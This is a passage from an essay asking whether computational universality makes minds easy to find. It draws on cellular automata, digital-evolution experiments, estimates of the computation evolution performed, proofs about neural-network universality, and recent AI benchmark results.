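In a footnote to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) distinguishes the capacities someone has from those they might have had. Surgeons could conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but that doesn't mean the actual Carter had the capacity to bear children. Similarly, a universal system that we would have to rearrange before it could factor numbers might have had that ability, but doesn't have it now.

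### Brains need preparation too

A defender of Wolfram could reply that brains also need a prepared starting state. Genes lay down much of the brain's wiring, and experience changes it. We don't call people unintelligent because their parents and teachers helped them, so it seems inconsistent to call a storm unintelligent because it needs preparation.

The reply is right that it doesn't matter who prepared the row. Block considers a related objection, that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He answers that if we built a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as our intelligence is our own even though it is largely our parents' work. By the same reasoning, a row of Rule 110 cells that ran a mind's program would be intelligent whoever had arranged it.

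But if the reply is right, intelligence depends on the preparation, so it is only as common as suitably prepared systems, however many universal systems there are. We know of processes that prepare brains, namely evolution, development and learning. A child who doesn't speak Spanish can learn it by living among people who do, without anyone rewiring her brain. Nobody has identified a process that would write a comparable program into a storm. The defender therefore needs premise 5, which is about how often such programs arise, to get from universality to minds.

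### The Turing tar-pit

A new computer with nothing in its memory is the most familiar example of a universal system without any skills. Its processor can execute any program, but it can't add up a bill until someone supplies a program that does so.

Supplying such a program may also be very hard. In *Epigrams on Programming* (1982), the computer scientist Alan Perlis warned of a "Turing tar-pit" where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy." In Rule 110, for example, factoring even a small number would require a vast arrangement of gliders. Perlis also likened the difference between a Turing machine and a modern computer to that between Edmund Hillary's ascent of Everest and a Hilton hotel on the summit.

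Some impressive abilities need only a short program, but that program may be too slow to be useful. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel about finding mathematical proofs. In principle, a program could do much of a mathematician's work by trying every possible string of symbols up to a given length and checking whether each one is a proof. But there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 binary symbols, or about 10^301, so the program would almost never find a proof of interesting length, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended.

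### Solving problems without universality

A system can also solve problems well without being universal. Suppose a device has to find a number between 1 and 1,000 and receives the answer "higher" or "lower" after each guess. It starts with 500, then tries 250 or 750, and keeps halving the range. It needs at most ten guesses, whereas trying the numbers in order would take about 500 on average. The device needs only a thousand internal states, one for each possible guess, and adding memory would not let it run other programs.

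Number guessing is a narrow skill, but Block describes a machine that can converse on any subject without being universal. He imagines a judge and the machine taking turns to type a sentence by teletype for an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

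Block's machine looks up its replies in a finite list and never works anything out. Aaronson points out that because the list is finite, a finite automaton could produce the same replies. Block thinks the method could also control a robot, since the robot's sensors could divide the world into a finite number of possible inputs, much as a digital camera does.

Block concludes that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. He adds that it would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, since its processing would be just as simple. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes.

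If Block's machine isn't intelligent, it shows only that a system can *behave* intelligently for an hour without being universal. The number guesser is better evidence that problem-solving doesn't require universality. Whether general intelligence requires it is less clear. People with enough paper can carry out calculations of any length, but Block's machine would need new entries, and blank tape wouldn't help. Block accepts that people with unlimited memory could probably converse indefinitely and that his machine couldn't. But he notes that nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, so this difference would never show up in a real conversation.

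### How large the table would be

Block's machine is possible in principle but far too large to build. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate of about 10^30 grammatical 20-word English sentences. His admittedly arbitrary assumption is that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations.

The programmers could save space by storing only one good reply to each thing the judge might type. The judge's remarks would still multiply the possibilities by 10^15 with every exchange:

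| Exchanges | Replies to store |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 |
| 2 | 10^30 |
| 5 | 10^75 |
| 6 | 10^90 |
| 50 (one hour) | 10^750 |

Even if each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could store one reply, the machine would run out of atoms at the sixth exchange. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its neurons, and it needs no more of them for the fiftieth exchange than for the first.

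Complexity theorists call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow polynomially with the problem's size, like n², and inefficient if they grow exponentially, like 2^n. The memory needed for Block's table grows exponentially, as does the time needed to search for proofs. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes such tables as minimizing computation by using enough memory.

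Several philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that efficiency is part of what makes a system intelligent. Aaronson reports their argument, which began as a reply to Searle, who had imagined a program that could pass for a person in conversation without understanding anything. Searle's critics answered that it is easy to believe a giant lookup table understands nothing, but that a program small enough to exist would have to represent concepts, learn and reason to hold the same conversation. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to accept that efficiency could determine whether a system is conscious.

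The argument is more convincing when it concerns only intelligence, because solving a problem well already means solving it with less computation than blind search. Aaronson's account of knowledge also supports it. He suggests that knowing Spanish, for example, means having a method for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable time. This explains how someone can know what 43 × 37 is and still be unable to name the factors of 1,591, because they have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring.

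Block objects to building efficiency into the definition of intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed counting a system as intelligent only if it gives sensible responses while averting an exponential explosion of search. Block points out that "averting" could mean avoiding the explosion altogether or only postponing it for long enough. If a system must avoid it altogether, people may not qualify, because the computation some of our mental methods need may grow exponentially on long enough tasks. If postponing it is enough, some version of Block's machine might qualify, perhaps one with a smaller vocabulary and a stock of conversational tricks.

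Block is right that a strict ban on exponential methods would be too demanding. His other point is weaker, because even with the whole universe as its memory, his table could handle only five exchanges before it grew too large to store. A table for an hour of conversation would have to be compressed by a factor of about 10^670 to fit, and a machine that still conversed well after that would presumably be working out most of its replies. So it seems better to treat efficiency as a matter of degree, and to count a system as more intelligent if it needs less time and memory to do equally well across the same range of tasks.

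### Theyssier's mirage

A universal system may run even the right program too slowly to be useful. In *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata*, Theyssier (2021) argues against the idea that universality has the same consequences under every definition. He describes two designs for one-dimensional automata, one that allows unlimited but slow computation and another that allows fast but limited computation.

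The slow design is a *freezing* automaton, in which cells can change state in only one direction, as wood burns to ash, so each cell can change only a fixed number of times. It can still run any register machine. Successive cells represent successive moments of the computation, and the number in a register is the time a cell waits between two of its changes. The next cell waits one step longer to add 1 and one step less to subtract 1. The computation never has to stop, because it keeps moving into unused cells.

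Cells that rarely change can't pass on much information. If a cell can change only ten times, passing on 1,000 bits requires about 100 bits per change, nearly all of them conveyed by when the change happens. There would have to be about 2^100, or 10^30, possible times for each change.

*Cold Dynamics in Cellular Automata* (2022) proves a precise version of this for palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. Suppose the middle cells had the same history for two different palindromes of the same length. The automaton would then also accept a word made from the left half of one and the right half of the other, because each half would be responding to the same events at the boundary. But that word isn't a palindrome. A correct automaton must therefore produce a different history in the middle cells for each of the 2^(n/2) palindromes of even length n. So a freezing automaton would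 need exponentially many steps to recognise palindromes, and it may not be able to do so at all.

Theyssier's more general result, in *Freezing, Bounded-Change and Convergent Cellular Automata* (2019), limits how hard it can be to predict a one-dimensional freezing automaton. The proof records each cell's history as a short list of changes and waiting times, which takes very little memory. This puts the prediction problem in NLOGSPACE, the class of problems that a machine allowed to make guesses can solve with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Complexity theorists generally believe that NLOGSPACE is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, one-dimensional freezing automata can't run every efficient program efficiently. Two-dimensional ones don't have this limit, because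 they can write each step of a computation on a fresh row, much as the DNA crystals do.

The fast design runs an efficient universal automaton, such as Rule 110, inside a bounded zone. A head sweeps back and forth across the zone and updates the simulated cells on each pass to the right. The zone loses one cell each time the head reaches an end. A zone of 2,001 cells can run 1,000 steps of Rule 110 in about two million of its own steps, which is a tolerable slowdown. The computation then ends because only one cell is left.

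| Design | Can run efficient programs efficiently | Can compute without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing automaton in one dimension | No, if NLOGSPACE differs from P | Yes |
| Shrinking zone | Yes | No |

For a given starting row, the future of a shrinking zone is decidable, because we can run it until it stops. In that sense the design isn't universal. But the 2019 paper shows that it is undecidable whether we can complete a partly specified starting row, with as large a zone as we like, so that a particular state eventually appears. Whether the automaton counts as universal can therefore depend on which question we ask.

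A brain is more like the shrinking zone than the freezing automaton, because it works fairly quickly, with limited memory and for a limited time. The shrinking zone would therefore be more useful for running a mind, even though it fails the usual test of universality.

Theyssier also distinguishes logic circuits that can work repeatedly from those that need to work only once. In one of his examples, a two-dimensional rule, each cell adopts the majority value in its neighbourhood after reversing some of its neighbours' values according to fixed signs. The rule can imitate any logic circuit once, but its gates can't all return to a usable state, and it isn't intrinsically universal. An animal with a nervous system like that might respond well to one emergency but be unable to respond to another.

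Universality doesn't guarantee robustness either. In a freezing automaton, a one-step delay can change a stored number by 1. Even if someone proved that the weather is universal, we still wouldn't know whether a storm could finish any useful computation before it died down.

### What universality does establish

A universal computer with enough memory and the right program can do anything computable. If everything a brain does is computable, including creativity and common sense, then such a computer could do it too, without any other kind of machinery. So could Rule 110 with a suitable starting row, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful.

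A computer could in principle converse like a person even if the brain's own processes aren't computable. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer could reach. Aaronson replies that a finite table could reproduce any conversation of limited length, so the limits of computability can't prevent a computer from passing for a person. Penrose could still claim that any such program would need an astronomical amount of time or memory. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this in 2011, and today's chatbots are evidence against it, because they hold long conversations using memory that fits in a data centre.

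Another possibility, which Aaronson credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai, is that an efficient program for imitating a person might exist but take exponential resources to find. A mind's program could then be small and fast, and universal computers could be everywhere, yet none would be likely to come across it.

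## How hard capable programs are to find by chance and by evolution

Premise 5 is that capable programs turn up readily in universal systems. We can calculate how readily they turn up in a process that only produces random bits. Evolution is harder to judge because it keeps whatever partly works. Most of the evidence on evolution comes from experiments with self-copying programs.

### The chance of hitting on one program

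Suppose a program is L bits long. If we toss a coin for each bit, every toss has to come out right, so the chance of producing that program is 2^−L. If we made one attempt for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, we would expect this many copies:

| Length of program | Chance per attempt | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1 in 10^30 | 10^50 |
| 266 bits | 1 in 10^80 | About 1 |
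| 1,000,000 bits | 1 in 10^301,030 | 10^−300,950 |

A program of a million bits, which is less than a typical photograph takes up, would almost certainly never appear by chance. The limit is about 266 bits, or 33 characters of ordinary text, and more time hardly raises it. If every atom had made 10^43 attempts a second since the Big Bang, the limit would be about 470 bits.

The same calculation applies to the claim that an infinite, random Game of Life grid contains minds. Suppose each cell starts alive or dead with equal probability. Any finite pattern has infinitely many separate places to appear, so with probability 1 it appears infinitely often. The game is universal, so if what a brain does is computable, some finite pattern would run a mind's program and the claim is true.

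But the minds would be very far apart. If the smallest suitable pattern filled a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, we would have to search a square about 10^150,500 cells wide to expect one copy. The pattern would also have to survive debris from its surroundings, which can travel one cell per step. An empty border that guaranteed 1,000 undisturbed steps would bring the total to nine million cells, and the odds of finding the pattern and its border at any given spot to one in 10^2,700,000.

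### Why the odds are better than that

The figure 2^−L is the chance of getting one exact string, but many different programs might do the same job. If only 100 bits of a 1,000-bit program affect what it does, the other 900 can take any values, and the chance rises from 2^−1000 to 2^−100. Premise 5 depends on the share of programs that work, which can be far larger than 2^−L.

A short program can also produce something much larger than itself. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits. Recording just one bit for each of the brain's 10^14 or so synapses would take about 16,000 times as much. DNA therefore can't list the brain's connections one by one, and development and experience must supply most of the detail.

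A person inherits at most 6.2 billion bits through DNA. A mind might need fewer, since much of our DNA has no known function and a simpler design might also work. But DNA does nothing without a working cell, and a brain needs a world to learn from. Even if only a tenth of the bits mattered, the chance of getting them all right by tossing coins would be about one in 10^190,000,000.

Random processes also favour simple results. A string of a million 0s is no likelier than any other string when we toss coins for its digits. But if we toss coins for a *program*, we might hit on a 100-bit program that prints a million 0s. In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis extended this idea to maps from inputs to outputs in nature and in mathematical models. They derived an approximate upper limit on the probability that a random input produces an output x:

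P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here K(x) estimates the complexity of x, roughly the length of its shortest description, while a and b depend on the map. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of about 1,000. Dingle and colleagues found this bias in RNA folding, systems of differential equations and a model of financial trading.

Simplicity bias supports premise 5 only if minds have short descriptions. It makes orderly shapes and repeated parts more likely, which may have helped evolution. But by the same formula, complex outputs are exponentially rarer, and nobody knows how long the shortest description of a mind is.

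### Searching through every program

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that runs all programs at once and gives shorter ones more running time. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share, so an L-bit program gets about 2^−L of the total. If that program finds the answer in t steps, the search takes about 2^L × t steps.

In theory, Levin's search is slower than the best program for the job by a constant factor of 2^L, where L is the program's length in bits, however large the problem becomes. If the program takes one second to run, the search takes about 34 years for a 30-bit program and about 4 × 10^22 years, or three trillion times the age of the universe, for a 100-bit program. The search also needs a quick way to check answers, and nobody has one for general intelligence, because a candidate would show it only by learning to deal with many environments.

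### How selection changes the search

Evolution can't have been a blind search of this kind. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Even if each had carried a completely random genome, the largest target we could expect any of them to hit would be at most about 133 bits, or 66 letters of DNA.

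Selection does better by keeping partial successes. Imagine a 100-bit target, and suppose that a correct block of bits gives an organism an advantage and then stays fixed:

| Bits that must be right together | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 10^30 |
| 10 | About 10,000 |
| 1 | About 200 |

The target is the same length in every row, but the rows differ in how much has to go right by luck before selection can act. This amount depends on the environment as well as on the program.

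Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested this with Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves imperfectly and compete for processor time. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written, 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Programs that performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings received extra processor time and so reproduced faster.

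The hardest function, EQU, marks the positions where two strings agree. Avida's only built-in logic operation was *nand*, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU requires at least five nands, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Avida had 26 different instructions, so the chance that a random sequence of 19 would match that program is about one in 8 × 10^26. The reward doubled with each extra nand a function required, from 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU.

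| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward. EQU still evolved when any one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, so success didn't depend on rewarding a particular one.

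Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those 35 were also used for simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that earlier mutation, so it depended on a change that had been harmful when it arose.

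Some readers might object that the researchers made success more likely by rewarding the intermediate steps. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a fair defence of the theory, but premise 5 also requires natural environments to reward a series of steps that leads to general intelligence, and in Avida people chose the rewards.

### Replicators from random programs

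Avida begins with a program that can already reproduce. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each and offered no rewards. The programs were in BFF, a tiny language whose ten instructions can move two heads along a tape, copy a byte from one head to the other, add or subtract 1, and repeat a loop. Most other byte values do nothing.

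The system repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result as a single program and splits it back into two. Because the instructions and the data share one tape, a program can rewrite itself or its partner. In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners took over the population within 16,000 rounds. Self-copying programs also arose in versions of the language Forth and in the machine code of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s.

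Replicators didn't arise in SUBLEQ, a Turing-complete language with a single instruction. The shortest one the researchers wrote in it was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, but billions of program runs in that variant produced none either. If every bit of a 25-byte replicator had to be right, the chance of producing it at random would be about one in 10^60, so this failure is not surprising.

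The 2024 paper credited most of the replicators to programs modifying themselves and one another, rather than to random luck. Two of its authors have since helped to revise that conclusion. The 2024 team could detect replicators only after a takeover, but a newer test recognises a single one by checking whether copies of its copies still work. With this test, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, compared the interacting programs with plain random sampling:

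| Method | Average number of programs tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Letting programs interact | 5,000,000 |
| Choosing every byte at random | 29,000,000 |
| Making about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but also favouring the byte 64 | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can place a head exactly one program's length away, at the start of the partner. The researchers chose that recipe knowing what a replicator needs, so it has an unfair advantage. But even uniform sampling was only about six times slower than interaction. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not unusually powerful at finding replicators, though it is necessary for them to spread.

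Their figures also show how misleading 2^−L can be. There are 2^512 possible BFF programs, but about one in 2^25 is a replicator, as if only 25 of the 512 bits mattered. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence for premise 5, at least for replication, but nobody has a comparable figure for minds.

A system can be computationally universal without supporting self-replication. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a universal cellular automaton in which moving heads act as Turing machines. Each head marks the cells it visits and stops if it enters cells marked by another head. A single head can run any program, but heads can't pass information to one another, and Cotler and colleagues proved that no active pattern can multiply without limit. They also proved that automata able to simulate every other automaton in their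 dimension, a form of intrinsic universality, always allow self-replication. This theorem guarantees that a replicator exists, but not that a random starting state will soon produce one.

### From copying to arithmetic

Copying is a narrow skill, so a natural next experiment is to test whether random programs can also learn to do something else. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes. They divided the programs among 32 niches, each with its own polynomial (a formula such as x² + 3x + 1) to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs was more likely to interact with another program, but it still had to copy itself.

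Both self-copying and arithmetic evolved, though at first they interfered with each other. The earliest successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time and filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which took only a few bytes and left room for arithmetic. Rewarding arithmetic made this change happen sooner.

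Progress on the harder formulas depended on contact between niches. When programs were paired only within their own niche, they solved only simple formulas like 3x + 1. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, programs also solved formulas containing x² and x³. Giving a single task the entire population, 32 times the size of a niche, was much less effective. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

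The useful intermediate tasks weren't obvious in advance. A training sequence that went from easier to harder tasks did worse than one that followed a path evolution had often taken. Programs also solved more of the harder arithmetic tasks when Cicala and colleagues built copying into the system instead of requiring it to evolve, presumably because all 32 bytes were then free for calculation.

### Are life and intelligence continuous?

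Agüera y Arcas draws a much larger conclusion from work of this kind in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that life and intelligence are both computational and that intelligence has been present in some degree since life began. He starts from von Neumann's replicator, which he takes to show that anything that reproduces must compute. To survive, a living thing must also anticipate its surroundings, including other living things, and he regards prediction as the core of intelligence. Replicators then join into larger cooperating wholes, as when the bacterial ancestors of mitochondria came to live inside other cells. In his view, brains and societies continue the same process.

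The history of mitochondria is good evidence that mergers can matter a great deal, but BFF provides less support for this. Knierim and colleagues, who include Agüera y Arcas, cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces of code into combinations above a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, though they no longer took over, and the strictest limits that allowed copying delayed them only somewhat. Even when the researchers forbade copying, a replicator appeared within 50 million rounds in 40% of runs, through adding and subtracting 1. The researchers still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they don't consider BFF a good model of it.

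We also can't infer from continuity how easily minds arise. A bacterium and a mathematician could be at opposite ends of a single scale even if the steps between them were extremely improbable. A BFF replicator is close to the bottom of that scale. Like a thermostat, it always responds in the same way, copying itself over whatever it meets, and it doesn't learn other methods when copying fails.

### Why these systems haven't produced minds

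None of these experiments has led to general intelligence. One reason is the limited space for programs. Cicala and colleagues say the 32-byte limit restricted what their programs could do, although with 64 niches some programs computed formulas containing x^6. But space can't be the whole explanation, because Avida's programs could grow, and one was 356 instructions long when it first performed EQU.

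Another reason is that the rewards run out. A BFF program gains only from skills that help it copy itself or survive being overwritten. In Avida, a program that performs all nine logic functions can earn no further reward for logic. Animals, by contrast, face predators, prey and rivals that also evolve, so their problems keep changing.

The rules for how programs interact may matter too. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts BFF's fixed interpreter with the work of Nils Barricelli, a mathematician who ran some of the first computer experiments on evolution in the 1950s. In his systems, norms defined the interaction rules. It is not yet known whether evolving rules would lead any further towards intelligence.

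Finally, the searches have been small. An Avida run executes about 10^10 instructions, and a run by Cicala and colleagues at most about 10^15. These experiments can't show that minds are rare, because they would probably fail to produce one even if minds were fairly easy for evolution to find. But more computation may not be enough, since Cicala and colleagues found that contact between niches helped far more than making the population 32 times larger.

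### The cost of repeating the evolution of brains

Several writers have estimated how much computation nervous systems have performed since they evolved. Shulman and Bostrom start with 10^19 living insects, each with 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. Adding other animals brings the total to about 10^25 neurons, and they assume that this many have been active for a billion years.

The computing power needed then depends on how closely we imitate a neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and a realistic electrical model about 1.2 million. More abstract models could cut the lower figure by a factor of up to 1,000, while more detailed ones could multiply the higher figure by up to 10,000. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to finish in a year, but multiplying their inputs gives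 a low end nearer 10^34.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report on AI forecasting. The computation performed since the first neurons was one of her six candidates for the amount needed to train a transformative AI system (Epoch AI, *Grokking bioanchors*). She assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, for a total of 10^25 operations per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 operations (calculation quoted in Sempere 2022, *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*).

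*Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* instead starts from energy, which it converts into operations at the rate humans achieve. It treats the results as upper limits because most animals are probably less efficient.

| Basis of estimate | Total operations |
|---|---|
| 10^25 neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| 10^21 nematode-like animals | 10^41 |
| Energy from food | At most 2 × 10^40 |
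| Energy used by brains | At most 6 × 10^40 |

A supercomputer running at 10^18 operations per second would need about three million billion years to perform 10^41 operations. Sempere objects that this total leaves out the environment, which nature provides but a simulation would have to calculate. Shulman and Bostrom agree that simulating the physical world in full detail would be utterly infeasible, but they expect a simpler environment, designed to favour intelligence, to work better.

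Shulman and Bostrom also expect large savings, because evolution wasn't a search for intelligence. Much of it went into other things, such as contests between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. They say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all we know. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 10^36 operations, still far beyond any computer, while saving 25 would reduce it to 10^16, which a laptop could perform in a day or so. The most optimistic figure is hard to believe, since the experiments by Cicala and colleagues may together have used more than 10^16 operations.

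Even 10^41 operations, or about 2^136, would be very few for a blind search. If the estimate is roughly right, evolution found human intelligence with far less work than randomly guessing a genome would take, so on Earth at least there was a path that selection could follow. But 10^41 counts only the operations in a search that succeeded. If most planets with life never produce minds, the expected number of operations needed to find one is correspondingly higher.

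## What trained neural networks show

Evolution tries random changes and keeps what works. People who train neural networks can instead calculate which changes will help, so their results test premise 5 for a directed search. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights act as the network's program, and training is a search for weights that work well.

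### Universal networks came before capable ones

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that neural networks can be universal, about thirty years before any network could converse well on most subjects. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) described a universal network with fewer than 100,000 units, and *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) reduced that to about 1,000.

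These networks are *recurrent*: they feed their outputs back in as inputs and can run for as long as necessary. They store the tape in the exact value of a unit, much as the fluid computers store it in a particle's position. In a simple version, the base-4 digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1. The symbols 1, 0 then become 0.31 in base 4, which is 13/16. To read the first symbol, a unit multiplies the number by 4, subtracts 2, and replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Here the result is 1.25, so the symbol is 1. Multiplying 13/16 by 4 and subtracting 3 removes that symbol and leaves 1/4, or 0.1 in base 4. Two such numbers, one for each side of the head, represent the whole tape.

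The proof needs units with unlimited precision, so these networks are as vulnerable to noise as the fluid computers. *Analog computation via neural networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) showed that networks whose weights can be any real number can compute even more than Turing machines can. The extra power comes from the weights, since the endless digits of a single real number could list the answers to the halting problem, but no physical connection could store such a number.

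Most of today's language models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, then repeatedly predicts the next token and adds it to the text. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of consecutive operations before it produces each token, however hard the problem is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results put transformers without intermediate steps inside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can output the majority value of their inputs.

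Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because the transformer can use its earlier output as a Turing machine uses its tape. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers can simulate any Turing machine. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that transformers with intermediate steps can solve every problem in P.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, object that many of these proofs allow a different transformer for each length of input. They prove that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its steps. Unlimited precision doesn't entirely solve the problem. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, spreads more thinly as the text grows. In a transformer with L layers,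 changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens can shift the output by at most a constant times

(ln n)^(L−1) / n

With two layers, this limit is 500 times smaller for a million tokens than for a thousand. So if a transformer must choose each token by a clear margin, changing one digit will not affect its output once the input is long enough. Other researchers have proved that transformers of constant size can be universal, but under different assumptions. Qiao and colleagues find that a transformer with finite precision can also be part of a universal computing system if it runs in a loop with a separate memory and simple tools.

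Existing language models can do this too. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) translated Neary and Woods's universal machine, which has 15 states and two symbols, into a *Lag system*, which works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system finds the rule for the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. Some rules have to add two symbols, because otherwise the string could never grow and the system would be only a linear bounded automaton.

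Schuurmans and colleagues wrote one prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply all 2,027 rules of the translation correctly, as long as it always chose the most likely token. The model is therefore universal if something outside it stores an unlimited string and shows it the right part at each step. But a printed table of the rules would do the same job and couldn't write an essay or summarise a book, so universality doesn't explain why Gemini can.

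### How training finds the weights

Siegelmann and Sontag designed their weights, whereas training usually starts with random ones. The network makes predictions, and a program measures how wrong they are. The program then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights at once. This method, *gradient descent*, is efficient because calculating all the adjustments takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. Selection in Avida used much less information, since it depended only on how well a whole program performed.

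If a network has three billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of getting one particular set of weights by tossing coins is 2^−48,000,000,000. But Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained language models of this size on 100 billion tokens in 47,684 steps. Training succeeds because very many sets of weights work, and because following the slope of the error usually leads towards one of them.

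Researchers already had gradient descent when Siegelmann and Sontag published their proofs. They later gained far more data and computation, and developed better designs and training methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 200 trillion times fewer than Cotra's estimate for evolution.

### What the trained systems can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

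Progress has since been faster. In its revised series, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, at least 16 hours, but METR considers its current tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably. The tasks are also all in software, so the horizon measures problem-solving better than generality.

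Chollet's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, comes closer to measuring general intelligence. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the ratio of the human's number of actions to the machine's, squared, up to a maximum of 100%. The human is the second-best of ten first-time players. A machine that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25%, which discourages blind trial and error.

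| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The best score in March was first reported as 0.37%, and ARC Prize later revised it to the figure given here. These scores all come from ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% with a set-up that preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels and developed its own shorthand for the rules of each game.

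Memory makes a large difference on this test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. The proofs about agents also depend on memory, but the practical benefit comes from a modest, finite amount.

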